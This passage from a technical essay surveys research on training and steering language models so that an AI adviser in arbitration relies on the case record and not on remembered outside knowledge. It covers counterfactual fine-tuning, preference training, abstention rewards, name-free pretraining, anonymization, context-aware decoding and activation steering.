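Abbas and colleagues also looked for signals that would make reruns unnecessary. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79 on the same scale. But more than half of their flags were false alarms, and the method needs word probabilities that the leading commercial models do not provide.

A changed answer is not enough to pass the check, because an adviser that always adds two days because it remembers a wet March would also change its answer when the staff alter the file. The staff therefore have to compare each answer with what the altered file supports.

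## Training experiments that teach models to keep to the record

The altered files that reveal when a model uses outside knowledge can also be used for training. If a developer rewards a model for following an altered file and penalizes it for answering from memory, the model may learn to keep to the record without being told. This is a form of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model's weights by training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Several groups have tried it and got large improvements on short passages. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, can make a model more likely to answer from memory.

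### How instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the record

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which means training it on many requests paired with good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that the model gets better at using documents early in this training but then loses much of the gain, even though some of the requests come with a document.

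One study fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters on three common instruction datasets and tested them during training on texts that contradicted what they had already learned. The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people, passages about invented world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word. Llama2-7B followed the text 30% of the time at first, rose to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its average score on standard tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge kept rising, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the decline. Explicitly telling the models to put the text first did not prevent the decline.

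Goyal and colleagues explain the decline with two kinds of training example. In one, the passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is what instrument Emmy played. The model has no memorized facts about Emmy, so it has to use the passage. In the other, the passage says the same about Einstein, and the model can answer from the passage or from memory. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's. Larger errors change the weights more, so these examples dominate and the model learns to use the passage. Once it does this well, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can reduce its remaining error on them by relying more on memory.

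The researchers derived this pattern mathematically for a much simplified one-layer model. They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The decline persisted when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test, and it also persisted when they kept only examples that came with a relevant document.

In the Einstein example, the passage and the model's memory support the same answer, so training on it rewards remembering as much as reading. A developer who trained an adviser on well-known past disputes and their correct outcomes would run the same risk.

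*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction sets depended on the supplied text, which is another likely cause. Marking the examples that did during training improved the models' performance on tasks that require reading a text.

Efforts to make models more accurate can also weaken their reliance on a text. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested five methods that help a model state what it has learned more reliably. They gave two Llama 2 models false statements, such as that Stan Lee created a certain wrestling show, and asked questions that required following the statement through several steps. Every method lowered accuracy. The worst case was a method called TruthX, which had raised the smaller model's score on a test of truthfulness from 37.6% to 54.2%.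 On the false statements, that model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 26.5%, a relative drop of 67.9%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 69.7%.)

These methods adjust a model's internal states or word probabilities as it answers, without changing its weights, so the result does not show that training for accuracy has the same effect. It still gives an arbitrator a reason to be careful with a model advertised as more factual, because greater confidence in what the model remembers helps with general questions but is harmful when the diary contradicts that memory.

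### Training on passages with a swapped answer

If examples in which memory suffices cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to train on examples in which memory gives the wrong answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds altered documents to its training data for this reason. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built a large supply of such examples from two older sets of questions and passages. Their program works as follows:

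1. It collects a bank of 76,953 names, places, dates, numbers and similar items from Wikipedia passages, and labels each with one of eight types.
2. For each question, it finds the item in the passage that matches the answer.
3. It draws a replacement of the same type and roughly similar length from the bank, and substitutes it everywhere the original appears.
4. It discards faulty results, for example where the replacement was already in the original passage.
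5. It records the replacement as the correct answer, so that training on the example rewards the model for giving it.

In one example, the passage originally said that the Virgin Mary appeared to Saint Bernadette at Lourdes in 1858. The altered passage says that she appeared to Kiyomori, and the model should answer "Kiyomori".

The program turned 174,640 questions into 99,094 usable examples. Most of the rejected questions had answers like yes, no or a descriptive phrase, rather than names, dates or the like. That is a serious gap for legal work, where many questions have such answers.

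The quality checks are also fairly weak. All 200 examples in an audit passed, but the audit was automatic and covered only one of the two sources. In an example from the other source, the target answer is "Sri Lanka", but the passage printed in the paper still names the Maldives. If the dataset contains the same error, that example would teach a model to give an answer the text does not support.

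Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so its value for training is unknown. Early experiments by Longpre and colleagues give the general approach some support, because training on documents with swapped names removed most of the models' reliance on memory. But Goyal and colleagues found that training helped only with material similar to the altered examples. A model that learned to accept swapped names in encyclopedia passages still had trouble with other conflicts, such as the altered sayings.

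Rewarding a model for accepting name-swapped text could also teach it to ignore general knowledge as well as outside knowledge of the case. For example, the program changed David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to Amritsar, which put Amritsar in Illinois and created a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. An arbitrator needs an adviser that would notice if a site diary placed a Chicago building site in India.

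### Teaching a model to prefer the record's answer

Preference training shows the model two responses to the same request and teaches it to favour one. *Context-DPO* (2024) applies a common version, direct preference optimization, to pairs in which the better response follows the document. The quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

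Here x is the question and document, y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability the model assigns to a response during training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Suppose the diary supports "five" but the model learned "seven" in earlier training. At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "five" and halves that of "seven", then with β = 1 the bracket becomes log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Raising the probability of "five" and lowering that of "seven" each reduce the loss.

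Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that models whose answers copied more from the supplied text made fewer unsupported statements. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, they trained models to prefer answers that copy heavily. They used 365 questions with passages and got results comparable to those of Context-DPO, which used 18,000 examples.

For each question, the researchers generated six responses. Three were ordinary answers, and three copied from the passage. Of the copying responses, one rearranged the passage's sentences, one also added short linking phrases, and one was repeatedly reviewed and rewritten until it copied enough. Software removed responses that were unfaithful, irrelevant or clumsy, and an AI judge ranked the rest. Where the researchers knew the correct answer, they added it to the best copying response and added wrong answers to the others,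 so that the model would learn to reach the right conclusion as well as to quote. This gave about five preference pairs per question, or roughly 1,800 in all.

On FaithEval's counterfactual questions, CopyPasteLLM scored 92.8% with Llama-3-8B and 89.3% with Mistral-7B, compared with 80.2% and 77.1% for Context-DPO. On ConFiQA, which also has questions about false passages, Context-DPO led by 5 to 8 points with Llama-3-8B, and the two scored about the same with Mistral-7B.

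The pattern probably arises partly because each method was tested on questions like those it was trained on. Context-DPO had trained on ConFiQA, and 241 of CopyPasteLLM's 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those 241 from the test, but the remaining questions were similar. The results are still good evidence that a small training set can change how a model handles short passages.

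Long and colleagues also compared the models' internal states with and without the passage. Training had changed how the model represented information from memory, but hardly changed how it represented information from the passage. They infer that the model had learned to rely less on its memory. If so, the outside knowledge is still in the weights but has less influence.

Copying passages from the record is useful to an arbitrator, who can check a quotation against the file in seconds, but it helps less with the reasoning that follows. An adviser can quote "pour abandoned 10:40" accurately and still use a weather report it remembers from outside the record to decide whether that counts as a lost day.

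*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) comes closer to penalizing that kind of influence. It trains a model to separate faithful answers from three kinds of bad ones, including answers that add outside information. In one example, the passage says that a company launched a civilian version of the Humvee in 1992, after lobbying by Arnold Schwarzenegger. The bad answer gives the right year but adds that Schwarzenegger had promised a cameo in *Terminator 3*. Most methods would mark this answer correct for "1992" and ignore the addition.

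On one test, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 57.3% to 76.0%, and about 1,000 training examples were enough. The test recorded only whether the answer matched the text or the model's memory, so it did not measure whether the trained model had stopped adding outside details to correct answers.

### Training with documents and training without them

A simpler approach is to include a relevant document with every training example, without altering anything. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two copies of each of three models on the same 29,000 examples, one copy with the relevant documents and the other without them.

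On eleven tests that supplied a document, the copies trained with documents scored an average of 5.5 points higher than those trained without them. The advantage was larger when the document contradicted the model's memory. On one such test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% after training with documents and 60.7% after training without them. While writing an answer, the copy trained with documents attended most to the document for 60.6% of the words. The other copy did so for 23.6% and attended more to what it had already written.

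This result and Goyal and colleagues' can both hold, even though many of these documents must also have agreed with what the model knew, because the studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, while Goyal and colleagues followed one model through its training. A model can lose some of its reliance on text late in training and still rely on it more than a model that never trained with documents.

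The copies trained with documents did worse when they had to answer from memory, but this matters little for an adviser confined to a record. Their scores on general tests of language and reasoning were almost unchanged (68.4% against 68.2% for Llama 3.1). For systems that must answer both from documents and from memory, Lee and colleagues tried mixing training examples with and without documents, and found that an even split gave the best balance. Using two separate models and sending each question to the suitable one did slightly better, at 56.7% against 55.6%.

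A tribunal could use the same arrangement. It could send the case file and questions about the facts to a model trained with documents, and general questions about building practice to a second model that is never given the file. The parties could then read the second model's answers as a separate document and dispute them.

### The same question with and without the evidence

All of this training teaches a model what to do when the record has an answer. It also has to learn to stop when the record is silent. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark asks each question with and without the necessary evidence, used the same kind of pairs for training. They scored each response as follows:

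| The text | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the evidence | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the evidence | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the lower row, even a correct answer loses a point, so an adviser that remembered the missing diary entry would gain nothing by using it.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the evidence for a question is missing, and the model answers three times and abstains once. Each answer scores −1 and the abstention scores 1, so the average is −0.5. The abstention is 1.5 points above average and each answer is half a point below, so training makes the model more likely to abstain.

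Zhang and colleagues compared paired training with two versions in which the examples with evidence came from a different source than the examples without it. One source had questions that required several passages, and the other had questions about a single passage. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3.1-8B answered without the evidence (over-answering) or declined with it (over-abstention).

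| Training | Over-answering, several passages | Over-abstention, several passages | Over-answering, one passage | Over-abstention, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Evidence present only in the several-passage questions | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Evidence present only in the one-passage questions | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

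In the mismatched training shown in the third row, questions with several passages never had enough evidence, so the model learned to decline almost all such questions. Paired training keeps the model from relying on format, because the two versions of a question look nearly the same. It raised the share of several-passage pairs that the model handled correctly in both versions from 30% to 61%.

A developer could easily make this mistake with legal data. If the examples of complete files came from court judgments and the examples of incomplete files came from letters by people without lawyers, an adviser might learn to decline whenever a file was badly written. It would then treat people without lawyers worse for a reason unrelated to their evidence.

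The proportion of the two kinds of example also matters. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training examples that contained the evidence. These are Llama-3.1-8B's results on the several-passage questions, including leakage (correct answers given without the evidence).

| Share with evidence (%) | Over-answering (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
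| 25 | 28.8 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| 75 | 36.1 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 52.8 |

A model trained only on questions the text could answer almost never declined, while a model trained only on questions the text could not answer almost always did. Training on an even mix of the two gave the best overall balance, but the model still leaked in 10.4% of cases, some of which may be due to chance. On the one-passage questions, the same model leaked in only 1.4% of cases.

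Training on an even mix was not enough for every model. Qwen3-4B still answered 35.2% of the several-passage questions without evidence, slightly more than before training. In the paired-training experiment, its rate was 15.8%. It is unclear why the two results differ so much.

### Does paired training stop a model from using its memory?

The reward has a weakness that matters for the second condition of a record-bound adviser, that outside knowledge of the case must not change the answer. When the text contains the evidence and the model's memory agrees with it, the model earns +1 whether it reads the answer or recalls it. The model could therefore learn to check whether the text contains an answer and then answer from memory.

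Zhang and colleagues' results on ConFiQA suggest that something like this still happens after paired training. ConFiQA, which they did not use for training, provides a true and a false passage for each question. Paired training cut Llama-3.1-8B's over-answering from about 46% to 11% on the true passages and from 47% to 12% on the false ones. But when the passage did contain an answer, the trained model still gave a wrong one about 5% of the time on true passages and about 34% on false ones, down from 12% and 52%.

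The false passages may be harder to read for other reasons, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers matched the model's memory, but answering from memory is the most likely reason for so large a difference on the same questions. Paired training seems to teach a model when to answer much better than it teaches the model to take its answer from the passage. Adding altered passages to the pairs would be a sensible next step, because the model could no longer earn the reward by answering from memory.

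The reward also favours a wrong answer over an abstention when the evidence is present. That suits a general assistant, but in a dispute a confident wrong finding can do more harm than a request for clarification. The researchers also tried a version that penalized wrong answers and abstentions equally, and the mix had much the same effect.

After paired training, scores on tests of mathematics, science and instruction following mostly stayed within a few points of where they had been. The earlier *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reported a larger loss. Training a small model, Vicuna-7B, on tasks that depend on a text made it more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%, and shorter answers did not fully explain the drop. The results may differ because of the training data or method. A tribunal should still test for such a drop, because an adviser that keeps to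 the file but ignores an order about what to decide is not much use.

### Separate answers from the record and from memory

Instead of suppressing what a model remembers, a developer can train it to report that separately. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, to give two answers to every question. One was supposed to come from the supplied passage and the other from memory. The training examples for one question, about which country borders both Belarus and Romania, looked like this:

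| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine borders seven countries, including both | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| A passage about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

With altered passages, the ordinary model gave the passage's answer 66.8% of the time, and the two-answer model 84.9%. A model trained on the same examples to give only the passage's answer did equally well, so asking for the second answer made no difference.

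Training on altered and unanswerable examples together worked much better than training on either alone. A model trained without altered passages identified an unrelated passage as useless only 35.6% of the time, and often copied its memorized answer into the space for the passage's answer. A model trained on both identified unrelated passages 99.5% of the time. Those passages were about completely different subjects, so this test was far easier than detecting that a case file is missing one entry.

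The model still sometimes mixed information between its two answers. After the researchers replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak in a passage on psychoanalysis, the model named Remak in both answers. In another case, the altered passage said that Ben Savage starred in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, but the model gave Johnny Depp as both the passage's answer and its own. When the passage was false, the two answers matched 18.5% of the time.

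The model's answers from memory were also poor. Given an empty passage, it was right 31.1% of the time, and only 7.4% of the time on questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. It tended strongly to repeat answers from that data. Larger models should remember more, but a second answer from memory is still only a guess at what the weights contain.

### Disclosing what the model remembers

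Separate answers from the record and from memory would let an arbitrator do something close to what the law requires before official or judicial notice. Suppose an adviser reports that the diary supports five days and that its memory suggests seven. The arbitrator then knows that the adviser has outside information, and can disregard it or give both parties a chance to respond, which the company in *Ohio Bell* never got.

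The comparison fails partly because judicial notice of a fact like this requires a source that the parties can examine, and a model's memory provides none. "The model recalls seven days" would give the contractor nothing to cross-examine. At most, the model's recollection could prompt the arbitrator to ask whether either party wants to submit weather records.

Disclosing the remembered answer to the arbitrator can also cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. In Wistrich and colleagues' experiments, settlement demands influenced judges even after a reminder that the demands were not evidence, and an arbitrator who has read "seven" may find it equally hard to ignore. It would be safer for the software to send the answer to a case administrator, who could disclose it to both parties or keep it out of the case.

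An operator can get two answers from a current model, without retraining it, by asking the same question in separate conversations, one with the file and one without. Long and colleagues did much the same to find out which words came from memory. The answer without the file shows what knowledge the model would bring to the case, but not whether the model used that knowledge when it had the file.

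### From short passages to case files

The training passages in these experiments are mostly short. Those in Faithfulness-QA average 763 characters in one source and 1,313 in the other, or about a paragraph or two. A construction file may run to thousands of pages, with the relevant entry in one exhibit and a correction in another. None of these studies trained a model on such files, so there is no good evidence that a model trained to follow a short passage would also keep to a record of that length.

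Legal judgment is a harder problem than length. A program can replace "Chicago" with "Amritsar" and update the correct answer automatically. But if a diary entry is changed from "heavy rain" to "showers", a person would have to judge whether the crew should have carried on, and therefore which answer to reward. Experienced arbitrators would sometimes disagree, as the judges did in *Ross*, and a model trained on their labels would learn from inconsistent examples. It might be better to train on intermediate findings that people can agree on, such as which entries record a stoppage, and leave the final assessment to the arbitrator.

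The evidence is mixed on whether this training transfers to new kinds of record. Zhang and colleagues' models also improved on a set of questions they had not trained on, but these were short factual questions much like the training data. Goyal and colleagues found little benefit outside the kind of conflict in the training examples. A developer who trains an adviser on construction disputes should therefore test it again before an agency uses it for unemployment claims.

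Training data should also include examples that reward the model for pointing out that an entry is impossible or that two documents in the file contradict each other.

Researchers could test the second condition more directly by changing what the model has learned in training while keeping the record the same. Lee and colleagues' study already includes most of what this test needs. They trained some copies of a model on true facts and others on false ones, and the copies trained without documents memorized the false facts more strongly. For the rain dispute, a developer could train one copy of an adviser on invented reports of a very wet March and another on reports of a dry one, then give both the same diary. If the first copy awarded more days, the difference would measure how much the outside reports had affected the award.

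## Removing or overriding a model's own knowledge

Training a model to follow the record leaves its knowledge of the case in the weights, where it may still affect an answer when the record contains little evidence or is unlike the training examples. A developer can keep the facts out of the training text, change how the model chooses its words, or alter its internal states while it runs, rather than rely on the model to ignore what it knows. An arbitrator can also hide the identity of the case from the model. All of these methods risk also removing general knowledge that an adviser needs.

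### A model that never learned the names

Most facts about a particular person, place or company reach a model attached to a name. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, therefore took the names out before training began. Their method works as follows:

1. Software finds the names in the training text and replaces each with a label, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might become "PERSON74 was born in GPE12" (GPE stands for countries, cities and states). Numbers and dates stay.
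2. Repeated mentions of a name get the same label within a document, but the labels do not identify the same person across documents. The model can follow a story without collecting facts about anyone in it.
3. The model trains from scratch on the altered text.
4. When someone uses the model, the software replaces the names in the question and documents, then restores them in the answer.

The researchers also trained a matching version of each model on the original text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one such pair, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

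| Test | Ordinary model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts with no documents | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| The same test with documents | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Detecting false statements | 64.3 | 74.7 |
| Everyday common sense | 34.6 | 39.6 |

The paper reports an average recall of 2.9% over two tests even when the questions keep the real names, so the model seems to lack the knowledge. The average is the same when labels replace the names, but that score alone would mean little, because no one could answer a question about where PERSON74 was born. Random gaps in the training text did not have the same effect, as a model trained with them still averaged 28.7%.

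The models trained without names also abstained more. When given passages from a Wikipedia search, one of them declined to answer 19% of a set of questions, compared with 11% for its counterpart trained with names, and its accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 35.7%. When the models could decide whether to search, the rate of unsupported answers was 13.2% for the model without names and 21.5% for its counterpart. The model without names also searched more often (56% of the time, compared with 41%), so a tribunal would have to ensure that the model's search tool reached only the case file.

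This method comes closest to meeting the second condition for a record-bound adviser, because the model mostly lacks outside knowledge of the case that could change its answer. But the evidence comes from very small models. The largest had 3 billion parameters and was trained on only 2.5 billion tokens, and the longest training run, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, used 20 billion tokens. Leading models are trained on trillions. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned their models separately for each test, so it is unclear whether such a model could work through an arbitration file.

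The software missed about 13% of the names. Cohen and colleagues expect the missed names to be mostly obscure ones that carry little knowledge, but this is less reassuring in a dispute about a small contractor, whose own name may be obscure. Descriptions can also identify people without naming them, and the dates stay in the text, so a model might still learn that a particular March was wet.

Developers can't easily convert an existing model. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its average recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. A model trained from scratch with only half of the names found by the software replaced still had an average recall of 20.9%. An adviser of this kind would therefore need its own training run from scratch, which few courts or arbitration institutions could afford.

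The model largely keeps its general knowledge, as the common-sense scores show, but also specialist knowledge about concrete that the parties might want to dispute. Removing names therefore doesn't separate permitted from prohibited knowledge in the way the law does. A model that never learned anything about Havana can't infer that a witness born there probably speaks Spanish, although an arbitrator is allowed to. The labels also replace nationalities, products and named laws. In a test question about whether a microwave heats a brick faster than a glass of water, the software replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195. A tribunal using such a model would have to put the relevant statutes and product data sheets in the file, which is more work but would let both parties see them.

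### Hiding the case from an ordinary model

Removing the names from the case file takes much less effort than changing the model. The model may still contain information about the contractor, but it can't use that information unless it recognizes the contractor.

Finance researchers anonymize past company reports when they test models on them, to keep the models from using what they already know about the companies. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two methods on transcripts of calls between companies and investors. The first replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders such as "ORG_1". The second had GPT-4o-mini mask the text, test whether a model could still identify the company or the date, and reword the text if it could, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.9% of the transcripts anonymized with the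 first method and 9.0% of those anonymized with the second.

Both anonymized versions made the model's judgments worse. The researchers asked it how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut within a year. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's estimate was associated with a rise of 6.1 percentage points in the actual downgrade rate when it read the original text, but only 4.7 and 4.9 points when it read the two anonymized versions. All these calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it can't have remembered the outcomes.

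Wu and colleagues then asked the model to quote the passages behind its assessments. Nearly 60% of the loss came from cases where it cited the same passage in both versions but interpreted it differently. In their example, laying off 10,000 people suggests deepening trouble at a failing retailer but discipline at a profitable technology firm, and the sentences reporting the layoffs are identical once anonymized.

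For an arbitrator, part of that loss is a benefit. If the model knows only from its training that the retailer is failing, the law excludes that knowledge even if it improves the forecast. The rest of the loss is harmful, because the masking also removed numbers and dates that were in the document. Keeping the numbers recovered more of the original assessment than keeping places did. In the rain dispute, the staff should keep "five days" and "10:40" and replace the contractor's name with "the contractor".

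Evidence from law is thinner. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) for the finding that language models posed little risk to well-anonymized Swiss court rulings but might in future. Models have improved a lot since then. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes newer work in which models inferred people's identities during ordinary analysis without being asked to. In a human-rights case from *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025), software removed the names and a model reworded the text, but the result still mentions a lawyer from Lublin, the Polish government and a "dangerous detainee" regime. A construction file has similar clues, such as an unusual building or the date of a flood.

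*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes exchanging names between texts instead of using placeholders. Swapping could mislead a model about which case it is reading, but using another real contractor's name would introduce that contractor's reputation, so an invented name would be safer.

Before anonymizing the record, the staff could check whether the model has learned enough about the case in training to affect its advice. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses a query in which the model gets only a company's name and a date and must classify the outcome as "up", "down" or "unknown". The staff could likewise give the model only the city and the month and ask whether rainfall was above average, below average or unknown. They should do this several times, in a separate conversation. Even if every answer is "unknown", the model may still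 have a vague impression of the contractor, so they should test for that too.

### Subtracting what the model would have answered anyway

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and then turning the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding changes the scores. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the record and once without it, and combines the results:

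adjusted score = (1 + a) × (score with the record) − a × (score without the record)

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the diary supports "five" but the model remembers "seven".

| Answer | With the record | Without the record | Adjusted, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five (record) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Seven (memory) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.5 = 1.5 |

The adjustment changes the model's answer from "seven", which led by 2.5 to 2.0, to "five", which now leads by 3.5 to 1.5. The record raised the score for "five" and lowered the score for "seven", and the formula amplifies both changes. With these numbers, any a above 0.2 changes the answer.

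The same exaggeration can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the diary and the model's memory both support "five", which scores 4.0 with the record and 3.8 without it. "Six", which appears in one of the letters, scores 2.5 with the record and 0.2 without it. "Five" scores much higher in both runs, but the adjusted scores are 4.2 for "five" and 4.8 for "six", so the model answers "six".

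Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. A blend that stays between the two runs can't overturn an answer that both prefer, but context-aware decoding goes beyond the run with the record, with no natural limit on how far. In their tests on a common set of questions, each with a correct passage, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 31.6% to 14.8% with a = 1. Even when the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, the case the method is meant for, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 21.8%.

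Part of that fall came from formatting, because an answer had to match the expected words exactly. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B began correctly with "Sudan" and then went on copying the passage. In worse failures, Qwen2.5-7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. A variant called AdaCAD, which corrects less when the two runs agree, did much less harm. On the three models other than Llama3-8B, it never lowered the score by more than about 8 points when the passage was right.

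Jiang and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model follows a false passage although its memory is correct, for example by naming Lyon as the capital of France. Their method reduces these failures by relying more on memory whenever the model is more confident without the passage. This would be wrong for a record-bound adviser, which would then break the rule against using outside knowledge in the cases where it knows most.

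Can subtraction make the answer independent of what the model remembers? As a simplification, suppose that the score with the record is r + w × m, where r is what the record contributes, m is the score from memory alone, and w is how strongly memory carries over when the model has the file. The adjusted score is then

(1 + a) × r + [(1 + a) × w − a] × m

Memory has no effect only if a = w / (1 − w), so w = 0.5 requires a = 1. A lower a leaves a bias toward the remembered answer, while a higher a creates a bias against it, much like that of the writers who gave away their secret word by avoiding it too thoroughly. Nobody can observe w directly, and it presumably varies from fact to fact, so a single value of a can't satisfy the second condition throughout a case.

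The run without the record also contains general knowledge. If the model would have said that rain stops concrete pours with or without the diary, the formula subtracts that too. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to subtract more selectively. They want to test trading models on past years without letting them profit from remembered share prices. Their second run uses a prompt chosen to draw out the model's memory of what happened next, rather than just leaving out the financial data. The strength a rises only on dates when the model is more confident about a company than usual, and falls to zero on other dates. The method treats steady confidence in a company as a general opinion and largely leaves it alone.

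Li and colleagues tested five models and report that the largest average fall in simulated returns for 2010 to 2020 was 67.1%. Four of the five models improved on general tests or lost no more than 1.7 points. This suggests that developers can subtract particular memories without ruining the model, though a fall in returns does not prove that only memories were lost. The method also spares general opinions, which suits investors better than courts. An arbitrator has to exclude a steady belief that a contractor pads its claims, which is a general opinion in this sense.

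In *Parameters vs. Context*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) limit the adjustment in another way. Their method, CK-PLUG, changes a token's score only if adding the document makes the model less certain, which they take as a sign of conflict between the document and the model's memory. An adjustable setting then controls how much the model favors one over the other. On one set of altered passages, Llama3-8B's memorization ratio (the share of answers that came from memory) was 42.1% without the method. Changing the setting could raise it to 71.9% or lower it to 9.9%.

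The ratio never reached zero for any of the four models in *Parameters vs. Context*, and on a harder set of questions Llama3-8B's lowest was 26.9%. CK-PLUG also usually isn't triggered when the diary and the model's memory agree, because the diary then makes the model more certain. In those cases, memory can still make weak evidence look strong.

All of these methods need the model's token scores, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, rules out commercial services that return only text.

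### Turning a dial inside the model

Other researchers intervene earlier, while the model is still computing its answer. At each position in the text, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Activation steering changes these numbers but not the model's weights.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the place where a model settles whether to answer from the text or from memory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that came in pairs. Both gave the same false passage, such as "Paris is in England", and the same question, but one told the model to use the passage and the other told it to ignore the passage. By copying internal states from one run into the other, they narrowed the choice down to a few layers in the middle of the model. They then found a single direction u in one layer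 that carried most of it. To set the dial, the software replaces the part of the state h that lies along u:

new h = h − (u · h) u + c u

With c = 6 the model answers from the passage, and with c = −6 it answers from memory, although the prompt no longer says which to do. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly both ways. The trained model got 83% of questions right using c alone, compared with 95% when it followed written instructions. The same direction also worked on the standard version of the model, which had no such training and got 73% right. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

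This is good evidence that the choice of source is partly separate from the facts themselves. A developer could in principle set the dial to "record" and leave the model's background knowledge untouched. However, the dial worked best when the model could copy its answer straight from the passage, and less well when the passage changed only one step of a calculation, for example by stating that 5 + 1 = 8 and leaving the model to work out (5 + 1)/2. Deciding whether "pour abandoned 10:40" counts as a lost day requires using the record and background knowledge together, and it is not clear that a dial between the two allows that.

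Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, needed no extra training. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. In one, the answer responded to the question ("Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Americas"). In the other it appeared in an unrelated remark about gardening. They averaged the model's internal states over thousands of such sentences of each kind and took the difference:

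v = (average state for unrelated sentences) − (average state for relevant ones)

Adding a multiple of v, the "arbitration vector", pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting one pushes it towards copying. Inducing copying took a much smaller multiple (3, against 30 for restoring memory) and barely affected the fluency of the text. It also worked from several positions in the prompt, whereas restoring memory worked only at the false answer.

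That asymmetry is less encouraging for a record-bound adviser than it sounds, because "easier" refers only to the size of the push required. With the smaller push, Gemma2-2B copied the answer from the text in at most 34% of cases on one set of questions. The larger push restored the remembered answer in up to 66%.

A bigger problem is how the copying test defined success. The text mentioned the false answer without connecting it to the question, in sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", and the model succeeded if it answered "Dublin". An adviser that behaved this way might report five days of delay because an invoice in the file lists five pallets of bricks. It should abstain instead, but the prompt barred the models from saying they didn't know. The three models had only one or two billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

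### Comparing the techniques

Each of these studies tested its own method on questions that suited that method. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on up to nine models under the same conditions. The techniques included fine-tuning, better prompts, two kinds of adjusted decoding, and a method that switches off the attention components most responsible for recall. The models read passages that supported the right answer, passages that conflicted with that answer or with the model's memory, and irrelevant passages.

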